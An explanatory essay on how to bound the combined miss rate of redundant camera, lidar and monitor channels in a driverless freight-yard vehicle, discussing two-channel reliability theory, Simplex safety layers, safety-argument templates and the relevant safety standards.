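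Researchers still disagree about the target. Thomas and Conrad report that analyses of automated driving functions have produced integrity levels from 1 to 3. safe.trAIn, a German research project on driverless regional trains, considers a failure rate of 1% appropriate in cases where the system is needed. A single module from the freight-train study would meet that limit even with a correlation of 0.2 between its channels. A team could demonstrate this in about 300 encounters without a miss, whereas the 10<sup>−7</sup> target takes 2.5 million encounters.

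The comparison with human drivers explains part of the disagreement. The simple assumption that a human makes one error in 1,000 hours leads to a strict target for the machine. But Thomas and Conrad cite a study of railway accidents that found drivers can avoid only 30% of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility, because they have so little time to see the obstacle and react.

A European regulation allows a simplified approval if a computer vision system has functions and interfaces similar to those of the driver it replaces. To support such comparisons, *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to obstacles, from controlled experiments that varied the train's speed, the obstacle's size and its colour contrast. A target based on such data would be lower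 and so easier to meet, but the public may not accept a machine that hits most of the obstacles a driver would have hit.

The choice of a conventional second channel also looks doubtful. In a report for the German standards institute DIN, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) consider conventional automation insufficient for the obstacle detection that driverless trains need. In its slides, safe.trAIn (2025) also assumes that only machine learning can do this, and notes that the rail sector has no safety standard for machine learning. If they are right, it may not be possible to build a conventional channel that misses only 4% of all obstacles. Gleirscher and colleagues allow two differently trained networks instead, but two networks are more likely to share errors.

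safe.trAIn also tried to build a safety argument for a learned obstacle detector. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, describe how the project listed 22 ways in which machine learning can undermine safety, then looked for evidence that developers had dealt with each one. It found suitable methods for most of them, including wrong labels and poor robustness. It could not show that a detector works reliably in rare and unusual cases, or that simulated training images are close enough to real ones. Extra channels would not necessarily close this gap, because they can fail on the same cases.

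Public data are improving. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) presents what its developers call the first shared tests for railway perception, including track and object detection. If developers ran several detectors on the same images and published which objects each one missed, they could begin to measure how often the misses coincide.

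## Relying on a simple second channel

Engineers can multiply two channels' miss rates only if they have evidence that the channels rarely miss the same people. For a strict target, gathering this evidence takes almost as much testing as measuring the combined miss rate directly. Engineers can avoid much of that work by pairing the learned detector with a channel so simple that they can hope to show it has no faults.

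The idea comes from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code had no faults, so its target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands (occasions when it must act). The backup does much less and is hard-wired, so it does not depend on software. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out what engineers can claim about the reliability of such a pair when either system can act alone.

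### Multiplying a miss rate by a doubt

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure. For a channel that stops the yard vehicle, a critical failure is failing to detect a person. A perfect channel may still break minor requirements, such as the format of its log files. A channel that matches its written specification exactly is not perfect if the specification omits people who crouch.

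Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so the calculation uses the probability that it isn't. Let *p* be the probability that the learned channel misses a person in an encounter, and *q* the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. If either channel can stop the vehicle, the system misses a person only when both channels do. A perfect channel never misses, so a system miss requires the learned channel to miss and the simple channel to be imperfect:

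P(system misses) ≤ P(learned channel misses and simple channel is not perfect) = *p* × *q*

The multiplication doesn't require the two channels to fail independently. A fault in the simple channel's software is present before the vehicle leaves the factory and remains in every encounter. Once we know the learned channel's miss rate, learning that the simple channel has a fault doesn't change the probability that the learned channel will miss the next person.

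The bound also allows for the worst kind of shared error, because it assumes that an imperfect channel misses everyone the other channel misses. For example, it would still hold if the simple channel had a fault that appeared only when someone crouched in fog, where the learned channel is weakest.

This reasoning doesn't work when both channels occasionally miss people, because they tend to miss the same hard encounters. The conventional channel in the freight-train study is such a channel, with an expected miss rate of 4% of obstacles.

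### Doubt about the two numbers

Testers can measure *p*, but *q* is a judgement. The evidence for a low *q* includes a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, good reasons to trust the specification, and tests with no failures. If the final tests reveal even one failure, the developers can no longer claim that the channel is perfect and must replace it. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *q* between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

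Doubt about one of the two numbers can also be a reason to doubt the other. If the learned channel fails more often than expected in testing, assessors may suspect that the developers misunderstood the task, in which case the assessors should trust the simple channel less too.

For example, the yard vehicle's assessors might see a 10% chance that both teams worked from a poor description of how people behave in the yard. In that case they would expect the camera channel to miss 5.5% of people, and would put the probability of a fault in the simple channel at 8.2%. Otherwise, their figures would be 0.5% and 0.2%. Both numbers average 1%, and multiplying the averages gives 0.0001. The correct calculation averages the products:

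0.1 × 0.055 × 0.082 + 0.9 × 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00046

This is more than four times as high. Littlewood and Rushby deal with the problem by setting aside a probability *C* that some mistake affects both channels, and assuming that the system then always fails:

P(system misses) ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) × *p* × *q*

The table shows their example next to one for the yard vehicle, with an invented *q*.

| | Littlewood and Rushby's example | Yard vehicle |
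|---|---|---|
| First channel fails (*p*) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Second channel is not perfect (*q*) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| Mistake common to both (*C*) | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Limit on system failures | 0.00002 | 0.00011 |

The value of *C* comes from British practice, where assessors often reject claimed failure probabilities below about 10<sup>−4</sup> or 10<sup>−5</sup>. *C* hardly matters for the yard vehicle, whose target is 0.001. The freight train may miss only 1.2 obstacles in a million, so *C* alone would be eight times its limit, however good the channels were.

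Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo developed an alternative that doesn't need *C*. They summarise it as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If assessors are 95% confident that *p* is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that *q* is, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. There is still a 15% chance that it fails more often than that, and the method puts no limit on how much more often.

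The yard vehicle's figure of 0.0001 reflects how unlikely the makers think it is that the simple channel is imperfect. It is not a miss rate that anyone would observe. The system misses nobody if the channel is perfect, but if it isn't, the system could miss up to one person in 100, and so could every other vehicle running the same software.

### What a proof can cover

So far, the calculation has treated the simple channel as if it contained only software. Suppose the makers choose a lidar channel whose only rule is to stop if anything taller than 30 centimetres stands in the vehicle's path within braking distance. They might be able to prove that the software applies this rule correctly to every possible set of lidar readings, but they can't prove that a person in fog will produce an echo.

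The probability *q* can therefore cover mistakes in the channel's design, such as faults in the software or its specification. Failures to receive a usable signal vary from one encounter to the next, so they belong with the ordinary miss rates. Littlewood and Rushby make a similar distinction for a monitor, whose readings may match the real event better on some occasions than on others. They say engineers should measure this match as reliability and not include it in a claim of perfection.

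The lidar channel can miss someone because its software has a fault or because it gets no usable signal, which gives

P(system misses) ≤ *p* × *q* + P(camera misses and lidar gets no usable signal)

The last term is a joint error like any other, and the makers have to measure it. In the replayed encounters from the foggy yard, the lidar missed 29 of the 100 people the camera missed. Of those, 17 were in dense fog and ten were behind trailers, so the lidar received little or nothing from them. The other two were crouching in plain view of the laser, and correct software could probably have found them. Even with a verified channel, the limit on the system's miss rate is about

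0.0001 + 0.0027 = 0.0028

or nearly three times the target. Almost all of it comes from the sensor, and no amount of proof would reduce that part.

Restricting where and how the vehicle drives would help much more. If it stays out of dense fog and slows down near trailer ends, all 27 of these misses disappear from the recordings. Having no misses in the remaining encounters, somewhat fewer than 10,000, shows only that the miss rate is below about 0.0003. Adding 0.0001 for software faults gives about 0.0004, which meets the target. The makers would need to confirm this on new recordings, because they chose the restrictions after seeing the misses.

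### Simplex designs

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed Simplex, a widely used way to combine a complex component with a simple one. In the original version, a high-performance controller runs the machine, and a simple, verified controller takes over if the machine approaches an unsafe state. Perception Simplex applies the idea to obstacle detection. A learned system drives the car, while a separate safety layer searches the lidar data for obstacles using geometry alone. The safety layer stops the car if it is about to hit something the learned system has missed.

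The safety layer's designers can state exactly which obstacles it will find. As Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, explain, its method of grouping lidar points is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the software's settings. An obstacle has to be taller to be sure of detection further away.

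This limit also sets a maximum safe speed. With invented values of 0.03 for *k* and 0.1 metres for *b*, the yard vehicle would be sure to detect a crouching person 70 centimetres high from 20 metres, but a person lying on the ground, 22 centimetres high, only from 4 metres. To stop within 4 metres with a loaded trailer and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, the vehicle would have to drive at no more than about 4.5 metres per second, slightly slower than its usual 5.

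The guarantee is that the car will not hit an obstacle merely because the learned system failed to detect it. But it depends on several assumptions:

- The lidar and the brakes work properly.
- The car stays below the maximum safe speed.
- The obstacle is standing still or moving away.
- The safety layer has no faults of its own.

The last assumption sets Littlewood and Rushby's *q* to zero; in a cautious safety argument, it would be a small probability. The third assumption is a serious restriction for a freight yard, where people walk into the vehicle's path. Bansal and colleagues note that the guarantee still suits motorways, where traffic ahead moves away from the car and a barrier separates the car from oncoming vehicles. They describe crossing traffic as an open problem.

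### The cost in false alarms

A simple channel that can detect any obstacle usually can't identify it. The lidar rule would stop the yard vehicle for a pallet, an empty box or a cloud of dust. If one harmless object an hour appeared in the vehicle's path, the simple channel alone would cause ten times the permitted number of false stops.

A proof may not help, because the specification itself may require stopping for a cloud of dust. Littlewood and Rushby give an example from American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor on the aircraft checked whether data from an electronic link were physically plausible, and it treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of a fault in the link. The aircraft then stalled several times and really did roll that fast. The monitor triggered a reset, as designed, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to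 recover.

Designers often respond to false alarms by restricting when the simple channel may act, but the restriction can make the simple channel depend on the one it is supposed to back up. In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumping of fuel between tanks, and a fault in the one in charge kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn the crew, but the warning system ignored it unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think this restriction was probably meant to avoid false alarms. The investigators recommended letting the device trigger the warning at any time.

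### Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex also makes unnecessary stops. It may brake for an obstacle in the next lane because its safety layer has no information about where the lanes are. The learned system has that information, but safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from using outputs that nobody can verify. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal and colleagues, May 2026) proposes conditions for relaxing that ban.

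In their design, the safety layer and the learned system exchange information. The safety layer can send the learned system the location of the missed obstacle and request a new plan, and it stops the car only if the new plan is also unsafe. The learned system sends lane positions to the safety layer, which brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

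The safety layer may use an output only if it neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane positions meet this condition in Bansal and colleagues' system. The output of an image-cleaning step that fed the obstacle detector would not, because a fault in that step could make both layers miss the same obstacle. Bansal and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the original guarantee still holds whenever lane detection is correct.

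The safety layer's errors are not statistically independent of the model's. Lane detection and obstacle detection use the same sensor data, and in the tested system, a single end-to-end model produces both. Glare could therefore make the model misplace the lane and miss a car parked in it. The safety layer would detect the car with its lidar but, using the model's lane position, might decide that the car was in the next lane.

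Bansal and colleagues give formulas for this case. Let a lane error cause an accident by itself with probability 0.2, and a missed obstacle with probability 0.9. Let the lane error also mislead the safety layer half the time. (These numbers are invented.) When both detections are wrong, the probability of an accident is

- 0.92 for the learned system alone,
- 0.20 with Perception Simplex, and
- 0.56 with Synergistic Simplex.

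They call the increase in overall risk marginal and note that neither design's guarantee covers this case. The increase may be marginal if the two errors rarely coincide, but they did not measure how often the errors do. Their statement that faulty lane detection introduces no new failure modes is also doubtful, since the older design would have braked for the parked car.

The designs were tested in a driving simulator, in daylight and clear weather, with one parked obstacle and no traffic. The tests imitated a missed obstacle by recording the learned system's actions on an empty road and replaying them with the obstacle in place. Each design had ten runs in each situation.

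| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex (lane positions only) | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane positions clearly reduced unnecessary stops, but completed routes still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the learned system alone. Ten runs without a collision are weak evidence of safety, since they are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26%. The safety claim depends on the proof, and the tests assumed correct lane detection throughout.

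The learned system in these tests could not accept instructions from the safety layer, so Bansal and colleagues tested replanning separately, in another simulator. The car got past the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. The researchers have not yet tested both directions of communication in one system.

### Monitors that use the same image

A monitor that assesses the learned detector using the same camera image costs less than a second sensor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) surveys the main types. Some monitors check whether the image resembles the training data, as SMIRK's second network does. Others look for unusual activity inside the detector's network, examine its scores, or check that detected objects don't appear and disappear between frames.

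In their survey, Ferreira and colleagues report that they re-tested several published methods and got unsatisfactory results, despite good figures in the original papers. Monitors based on the detector's scores showed promise at recognising unfamiliar or altered images, but seemed to do worse at finding the detector's mistakes. These tasks differ because a detector can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on a familiar one. They conclude that research does not yet show which methods work best. Two years later, Bansal and colleagues wrote that methods for estimating a network's uncertainty can flag unreliable outputs but provide no guarantees.

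Many of these monitors are themselves trained models, so nobody can plausibly call them perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound doesn't apply. The makers would have to measure how often the detector misses a person without the monitor raising an alarm. In their templates for safety arguments, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) advise that showing independence takes more care for different algorithms working on the same input than for separate sensors.

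A monitor can still help when the whole image is poor. It may recognise fog or a dirty lens and slow the vehicle down, even though it can't find a person hidden by the fog.

False alarms are a bigger obstacle than they appear from the published figures. One common measure in Ferreira and colleagues' survey is the share of bad inputs a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of good ones. In the yard, a monitor at that setting would reject 50 of the 1,000 empty windows each hour. If every rejection stopped the vehicle, it would stop 500 times as often as the operator allows, so the makers would need to know how many misses the monitor catches when set to reject far fewer good inputs.

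Ferreira and colleagues are more positive about checking the detector against another sensor, which they consider very powerful for tasks involving position and shape. For example, a lidar can detect an object where the camera channel reports a clear path.

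## Stating the assumptions in a safety argument

The yard vehicle passed its test of 9,000 encounters because the upper bound on its miss rate was 0.00088, below the target of 0.001. But the test covered only the people who crossed its path, with one set of sensors and one version of the software. The safety argument has to explain why the vehicle is just as likely to detect the next person who crosses the yard.

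### The argument for the yard vehicle

There are several notations for safety arguments. Paterson and colleagues use Goal Structuring Notation, which gives context and assumptions their own boxes next to each claim. Bloomfield and colleagues use Claims, Arguments, Evidence, in which an argument is the step from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim. Each step also has a side claim that explains why it is valid. Side claims are easy to leave out, but most of the difficulty in an argument about combined sensors is in justifying them.

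For the yard vehicle, the top claim could be: "In this yard, at up to 5 metres per second and with visibility of at least 50 metres, the vehicle fails to detect at most one person in 1,000 in time to stop, and makes at most one false stop in ten hours." (The visibility limit is invented.) The smaller claims and their evidence are:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The camera channel misses at most 1% of people, and the radar and thermal channels at most 2% each | Recordings of the test encounters, replayed through each channel |
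| Two or more channels miss the same person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | The same recordings, compared with radio tags and lamp-post cameras |
| The vehicle stops whenever two channels report the same person before the deadline | Tests of all eight combinations of reports, with measured delays |
| The vehicle slows down or stops if it loses a channel | Tests with a covered lens, a frozen image and a cut cable |
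| False stops are rarer than one in ten hours | At least 30 hours of driving across the yard without a false stop |

The side claim is that these five claims together imply the top claim. This is fairly easy to defend for misses, because the testers counted misses by the whole vehicle, so the bound of 0.00088 already includes late reports, failed matches and people whom several channels missed. If the makers had tested each channel separately and calculated the combined rate, they would have had to justify the calculation to support the side claim, including a limit on how often the channels miss the same people.

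The claims about single channels don't enter the calculation when the makers test the whole vehicle. They are still useful because they show how the vehicle will perform after losing a channel, and they help explain why it passed. A camera channel that missed 30% of people would be a warning sign even if the other two channels had detected those people in the test.

### Assumptions and what would defeat them

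Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, such as a log showing that the vehicle failed to detect five people in a week. An undercutting defeater removes support for a claim that may still be true. For example, if the testers had found people in the recordings only by looking at the camera images, the vehicle might still meet its target, but the test would no longer be good evidence that it does.

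The makers can write down a possible defeater for each assumption before anyone has found one:

| Assumption | Evidence for it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test encounters resemble those in normal work | A survey of who walks in the yard, where, and in what weather | More than 6.5% of encounters are hard, or the test left out a group of people |
| Joint misses are rare enough | Encounters recorded by all channels, with an outside reference | New joint misses that raise the upper bound above the target |
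| The makers have examined everything the channels share | Wiring plans, calibration records, software lists, and the origin of all data and labels | A fuse, clock, code library or labelling team that serves two channels and appears in no analysis |
| All channels cover the same space at the same time | Measured fields of view and timestamps | An area that one channel cannot cover, or a clock that drifts |
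| The combining logic is reliable | Tests, code review and measured delays | Two matching reports that did not stop the vehicle |
| The vehicle detects the loss of a channel | The time it took to detect each deliberate fault | A frozen channel that the software counted as reporting nobody |
| False alarms are too rare for anyone to weaken the rule | Records of false stops and of changes to settings | Staff who override stops, or a threshold that someone raised after complaints |

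The vehicle passed its test narrowly. A single miss among the 8,000 ordinary encounters would have raised the upper bound to about 0.0011, above the target. The vehicle could therefore have passed only because the reference overlooked one person whom the vehicle also missed. Two people should check the lamp-post footage separately, and the makers should record how often the two checkers disagree.

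Paterson and colleagues judge whether test data resemble normal work by four criteria: relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. In the yard, relevant data come from the same sensors at the same height, in similar surroundings. Complete data cover every condition in the operating domain, and balanced data include enough encounters in each. Accurate data have correct labels.

Completeness is the hardest to achieve. For their stop sign detector, Paterson and colleagues list six features that could affect performance, including rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. Each has three or four levels, giving 1,728 combinations. If the yard had as many, 9,000 encounters would average about five per combination. The makers therefore have to argue that most combinations behave like the ones they tested, perhaps by showing that only a few features affect the miss rate. The National Academies warn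 that developers can't check before deployment whether their data vary in every way that matters for recognising unfamiliar objects and conditions.

The visibility limit in the top claim is also an assumption, because something has to detect when visibility falls below 50 metres. If a learned fog detector does this, it will make errors too. Suppose that thicker fog would account for 2% of encounters, the vehicle misses a quarter of people in it, and the fog detector fails to recognise it one time in ten. This adds

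0.02 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.0005

to the miss rate, about four times the margin left by the test. A simple visibility meter on a lamp post might be easier to defend.

Shared parts are easier to find in the hardware, such as a common power cable, than in the development process, where two channels may share labelling instructions or the program that scores the tests. In the example from Werling and colleagues, developers train the radar, lidar and camera channels on independent datasets from the field and check their shared training and evaluation tools for errors. These precautions are sensible, but the networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on separate data still shared many errors. Such precautions can therefore support the measured joint error rate but not replace it.

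The National Academies recommend that a separate team do the verification and collect its own data. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, and treat good agreement as an important sign that the requirements are valid. Agreement is weaker evidence if all the teams overlooked the same thing, as several of Knight and Leveson's programmers did. For example, the teams' requirements could still agree if none of them had thought of visitors on bicycles.

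A gap in coverage makes the two-of-three rule stricter. Outside the thermal camera's field of view, both the camera and the radar must report a person, and with the original error rates at least one of them fails to in 3% of encounters. If 5% of people approached from there, these encounters alone would add 0.0015 to the miss rate. A test in which everyone walks straight across the vehicle's path would not reveal the problem, so the makers should also send people in from the side while the vehicle turns.

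A lost channel has the same effect in every direction. With the test's bound of 0.00088, the total stays below the target only if the thermal camera has an unnoticed failure less than 0.4% of the time. For a vehicle that works 5,000 hours a year, that is about 20 hours. With a check at the start of each day, a fault would go unnoticed for about seven working hours on average, so the limit would allow about three thermal camera failures a year. That leaves no allowance for failures of the other two channels, and a check every few minutes would be much safer.

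The table should include false alarms because people react to them. If the vehicle keeps stopping for a signpost, a manager may ask that it stop only when all three channels agree. With the original error rates, this change would raise the miss rate from 0.0008 to 0.05, even though the sensors and networks would be the same and each claim about a single channel would still be true.

### Claiming less when the evidence is partial

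Some assumptions will have only partial support. The makers can still claim some credit if they identify the encounters affected by the gap in the evidence, assign them the highest miss rate that the evidence allows, and recalculate the overall miss rate.

Suppose that 10% of the people on foot in the yard are visiting lorry drivers, who don't wear tagged vests and whom the testers did not record. The bound of 0.00088 then applies to only 90% of encounters. The makers go back to the lamp-post footage and find 300 encounters with visitors, none of whom the vehicle missed. The upper bound for visitors is about 3 ÷ 300, or 0.01, so the new total is

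0.9 × 0.00088 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0018

The vehicle no longer meets its target, even though it detected every visitor. About 1,450 visitor encounters without a miss would restore the claim. (Adding a third bound also lowers the overall confidence from 95% to at least 90%, unless the makers use stricter bounds.) The makers could instead narrow the claim by requiring visitors to stay in their cabs, but they would then need evidence that visitors obey.

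Sometimes the makers know each channel's error rates but have no data on joint errors. With an "either channel" rule, they can then claim only the miss rate of the better channel, so the other one earns no credit. The two-of-three rule is less forgiving. The channels miss 1%, 2% and 2% of people, and every system miss uses up at least two channel misses, so the system could miss up to

(0.01 + 0.02 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.025

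of encounters. This is worse than the camera channel alone. The worst case is unlikely, but without joint data the makers cannot rule it out. They might then claim no reduction in misses from the extra sensors, only fewer false stops, if they had tested those directly.

Other doubts affect every encounter at once. For example, the test equipment might have been faulty, or the staged encounters might have been too easy. Bloomfield and colleagues show how to record such a doubt next to the claim and adjust the confidence accordingly, but they describe the calculation as a research topic. Assessors often reduce each doubt until they judge that it no longer matters.

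A rough calculation can show how small the doubt has to be. If the test is sound, we use the bound of 0.00088, and if it isn't, suppose the vehicle misses 1% of people. With a 5% chance that the test is unsound, the average is

0.95 × 0.00088 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0013

The average stays below the target only if the chance of an unsound test is less than about 1.3%. Nobody can measure that chance to a tenth of a percentage point, so the argument should not present the figure as a test result. But it does show that a 12% margin is too small to allow for ordinary doubts about a test.

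### Hardware failures and a trained model's errors

Engineers developed most of the rules on redundancy for parts that wear out or break. Before applying such a rule to a learned detector, the makers should separate three kinds of error:

| | Random hardware failure | Software fault | Trained model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A power supply burns out | The code mixes up two timestamps | The network misses a crouching person |
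| When it recurs | At an unpredictable time, in one vehicle | In the same conditions, in every vehicle | With the same image, in every vehicle |
| Usual evidence | Failure rates of the parts | A careful development process | Error rates measured in encounters |
| Does an identical second channel help? | Yes | No | Hardly |

A typical network that misses a crouching person in an image will miss that person every time we replay the image. This error is systematic, but we describe it with a probability because what happens in the yard is random, and nobody knows who will crouch in front of the vehicle next.

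Werling and colleagues use different evidence for each kind of failure. Where the standard requires it, they calculate hardware failure rates from parts databases. For software faults, they follow a prescribed development process, because there is no broadly accepted way to validate software reliability statistically. For the errors of trained models, they use experiments and field data. A safety argument that combines all three in one failure rate will probably hide the least certain figure.

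### What the standards allow

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, is the source of a common misunderstanding about redundancy. Developers classify each hazard by how often the situation arises, how well people can control it and how badly it could injure them. They then assign it an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Less serious hazards need only ordinary quality management. The level determines how rigorously developers must design, review and test the parts involved.

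Decomposition lets developers divide a requirement between redundant elements. For example, two elements developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement. This reduces the rigour required for each element, but it does not justify multiplying their miss rates, because the decomposition rule does not specify how often either element misses a person.

Decomposition also has two conditions that are hard for learned detectors to meet. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself. Werling and colleagues describe a car in a traffic jam that must brake for a vehicle stopped partly in its lane. They want this scenario to cause at most one serious injury in a billion hours. It occurs about once in 50 hours, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury, so the permitted failure probability is

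10<sup>−9</sup> ÷ (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>

The hazard is rated ASIL B, and the design has radar, camera and lidar channels with a two-of-three rule. No channel detects every stopped vehicle, so none meets the requirement alone. Werling and colleagues therefore conclude that developers must build all three channels to ASIL B, as if there were no redundancy. The redundancy counts only in their separate statistical estimate of missed vehicles. They would like a revised standard to accept a numerical analysis instead, but its assumptions would first need wide agreement.

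This limit reflects the scope of the standard. According to ISO, the part on decomposition and dependent failures does not address the nominal performance of electronic systems, which includes problems such as a radar that works as designed but misses a person beside a steel trailer. The 2018 edition of that part is still current, and comments on a working draft of its replacement closed in March 2026. A draft of the software part is at the enquiry stage, when ISO members comment and vote. The standard covers road vehicles in series production, so it may not formally apply to a vehicle that never leaves a freight yard.

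ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its perception or decisions are not good enough, so claims about missed people and joint errors belong under it. For cars that drive themselves without constant supervision, it suggests breaking down a limit on total risk into performance targets for components, but Werling and colleagues complain that it is vague about how to do this. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, with much more attention to data and tools. It assumes that somebody has already derived the error target for each learned component, and Werling and colleagues note that this step is unsolved. Neither document gives the makers a formula for how much credit to give a second sensor.

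IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic safety systems and gives numerical ranges for its four safety integrity levels:

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10<sup>−5</sup> to 10<sup>−4</sup> | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |
| 3 | 10<sup>−4</sup> to 10<sup>−3</sup> | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 2 | 10<sup>−3</sup> to 10<sup>−2</sup> | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
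| 1 | 10<sup>−2</sup> to 10<sup>−1</sup> | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |

The yard vehicle must detect someone every hour, so the hourly figures apply. The figures per demand, which would put its target of 0.001 misses per encounter on the border between levels 2 and 3, are for functions needed no more than about once a year. The vehicle's permitted collision rate of 0.0001 per hour is ten times too high even for level 1, so an operator who required any integrity level would have to set a much stricter target.

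To claim a level, developers must reach the required failure rate and also follow the methods that the standard prescribes for that level. A field test can't replace those methods.

The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, is still in force. The third should appear in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. The draft of part 2 adds requirements on common cause failures, which matter for any argument from redundancy. The draft of part 1 contains a clearer distinction between the integrity level a function requires and the "systematic capability" of a component, meaning how well its development guards against design faults. The draft also sets levels of independence for the people who carry out assurance. Voting on both parts is due to close on 13 November 2026. IEC registered the final draft of part 3, on software, in June.

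UL 4600, the standard that the freight-train researchers turned to, instead requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and logical reasoning, according to the National Academies. Bloomfield and colleagues count it among the standards that set objectives without prescribing how to meet them. A team can therefore claim credit under UL 4600 for a measured joint miss rate, but it has no rule to cite and must persuade its assessor.

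IEC TS 62998, a 2019 technical specification for sensors that protect people near machinery, is closer to the yard vehicle's task and also covers systems that combine several sensors. Aviation has development assurance levels from A to E, and its guidance lets two independently developed parts have lower levels than the function they share. As with decomposition under ISO 26262, the levels describe how carefully people developed the parts. In a 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency suggests adding a layer of protection, such as monitoring a learned component's output and falling back on a conventional system, when evidence about the component is insufficient.

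### A template for a learned sensor and its monitor

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote their templates for a British defence laboratory. One covers a system that pairs a learned sensor with a monitor, and divides the top claim into three:

- The sensor meets its own requirement.
- The monitor's guards detect when the system leaves the conditions or behaviour in which it is safe.
- A recovery action then brings the system back to safety.

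They consider this structure ordinary. The difficult part is the side claim that the sensor, guards and recovery action together make the system safe.

The template has three kinds of guard, which suit different problems. An environment guard checks for conditions in which the sensor is known to perform badly. For example, it could use a light meter to detect dusk in the yard. A health guard looks for signs of trouble inside the learned component, for example by altering an image slightly and checking whether the detector's answer changes. A behaviour guard compares inputs and outputs with fixed limits, and would flag a person who appeared to move at 50 metres per second. The altered-image test would not work as an environment guard, because the detector can give the same wrong answer for an unfamiliar image and its altered version.

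In the template, only the sensor uses machine learning. The guards need stronger evidence than the sensor, and that evidence is easier to obtain for conventional software. Before building a monitor, designers also need to show that they can define a safe and useful area of operation, and that the guards can detect the system leaving it in time for recovery to work. A tiny change in the image can still switch a detector's answer between "person" and "no person", and a behaviour guard will not react if both answers are within the permitted limits.

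Bloomfield and colleagues collected possible defeaters in workshops with outside experts. One is that the sensor and the guard have too much in common, such as a reliance on GPS or poor performance in the same situations. The researchers suggest using different input data and separate computers, or accepting some dependence and allowing for it in the confidence calculation. Another defeater is that the guard intervenes too readily and makes the wider system less safe. Their remedies for other defeaters include collecting more evidence, simplifying the design and narrowing the claim.

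Bloomfield and colleagues also give examples of claims that existing evidence might support, which they call rather speculative. The gap between evidence and claim is often larger than it looks. In one example, two cameras with different algorithms each detect 85% of vehicles, and the claim is that both miss a vehicle 2% of the time. The 2% is roughly 0.15 × 0.15, so it depends on test results showing that the cameras fail independently. Without those results, the evidence shows only that both cameras miss a vehicle at most 15% of the time. They add that the figure will vary with weather and time of day, and recommend using the worst case if possible.

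Someone might also claim that testers have observed sensor failures to be independent "with 90% confidence". This has the same weakness as the chi-squared test for independence. An upper bound on joint misses would be a better claim.

In a third example, a pedestrian tracker followed 41% of people and lost 19% over 20 consecutive images. The corresponding claim in the safety argument is that the tracker identifies 80% of pedestrians who are visible for at least a second. This seems to count as successes the 40% who were neither fully followed nor lost, and an assessor should ask what happened to them.

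The limits are clearer in the traffic light example. The claims are that there is 60% confidence that the system identifies 95% of the lights in the city of Vitoria, that the vehicle drives itself only there, and that its maps are up to date. However, 60% confidence is low. Identifying 18 lights in a row without a miss would be enough to reach it.

Bloomfield and colleagues also calculate that if five independent sensors each detect 90% of objects, a majority of them detects 99.1%. They expect some dependence in practice and ask for a limit on it. Suppose, for example, that all five sensors miss the same 5% of objects, perhaps because no training set included them, but that each sensor still detects 90% overall and the remaining errors are independent. The majority then detects only about 95% of objects, and its miss rate is nearly six times the rate calculated for independent sensors.

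### Questions for an assessor

An assessor who did not build the system can test the argument with questions like these:

- What exactly counts as an encounter, a miss and a false alarm, and do all the figures use the same definitions?
- Who chose the test encounters, and which people, places or weather did they leave out?
- How would the testers know about a person whom every channel missed?
- Did anyone measure joint errors, or does the argument multiply the rates of separate channels?
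- What is the upper bound on the joint miss rate, and how many extra misses would push it over the target?
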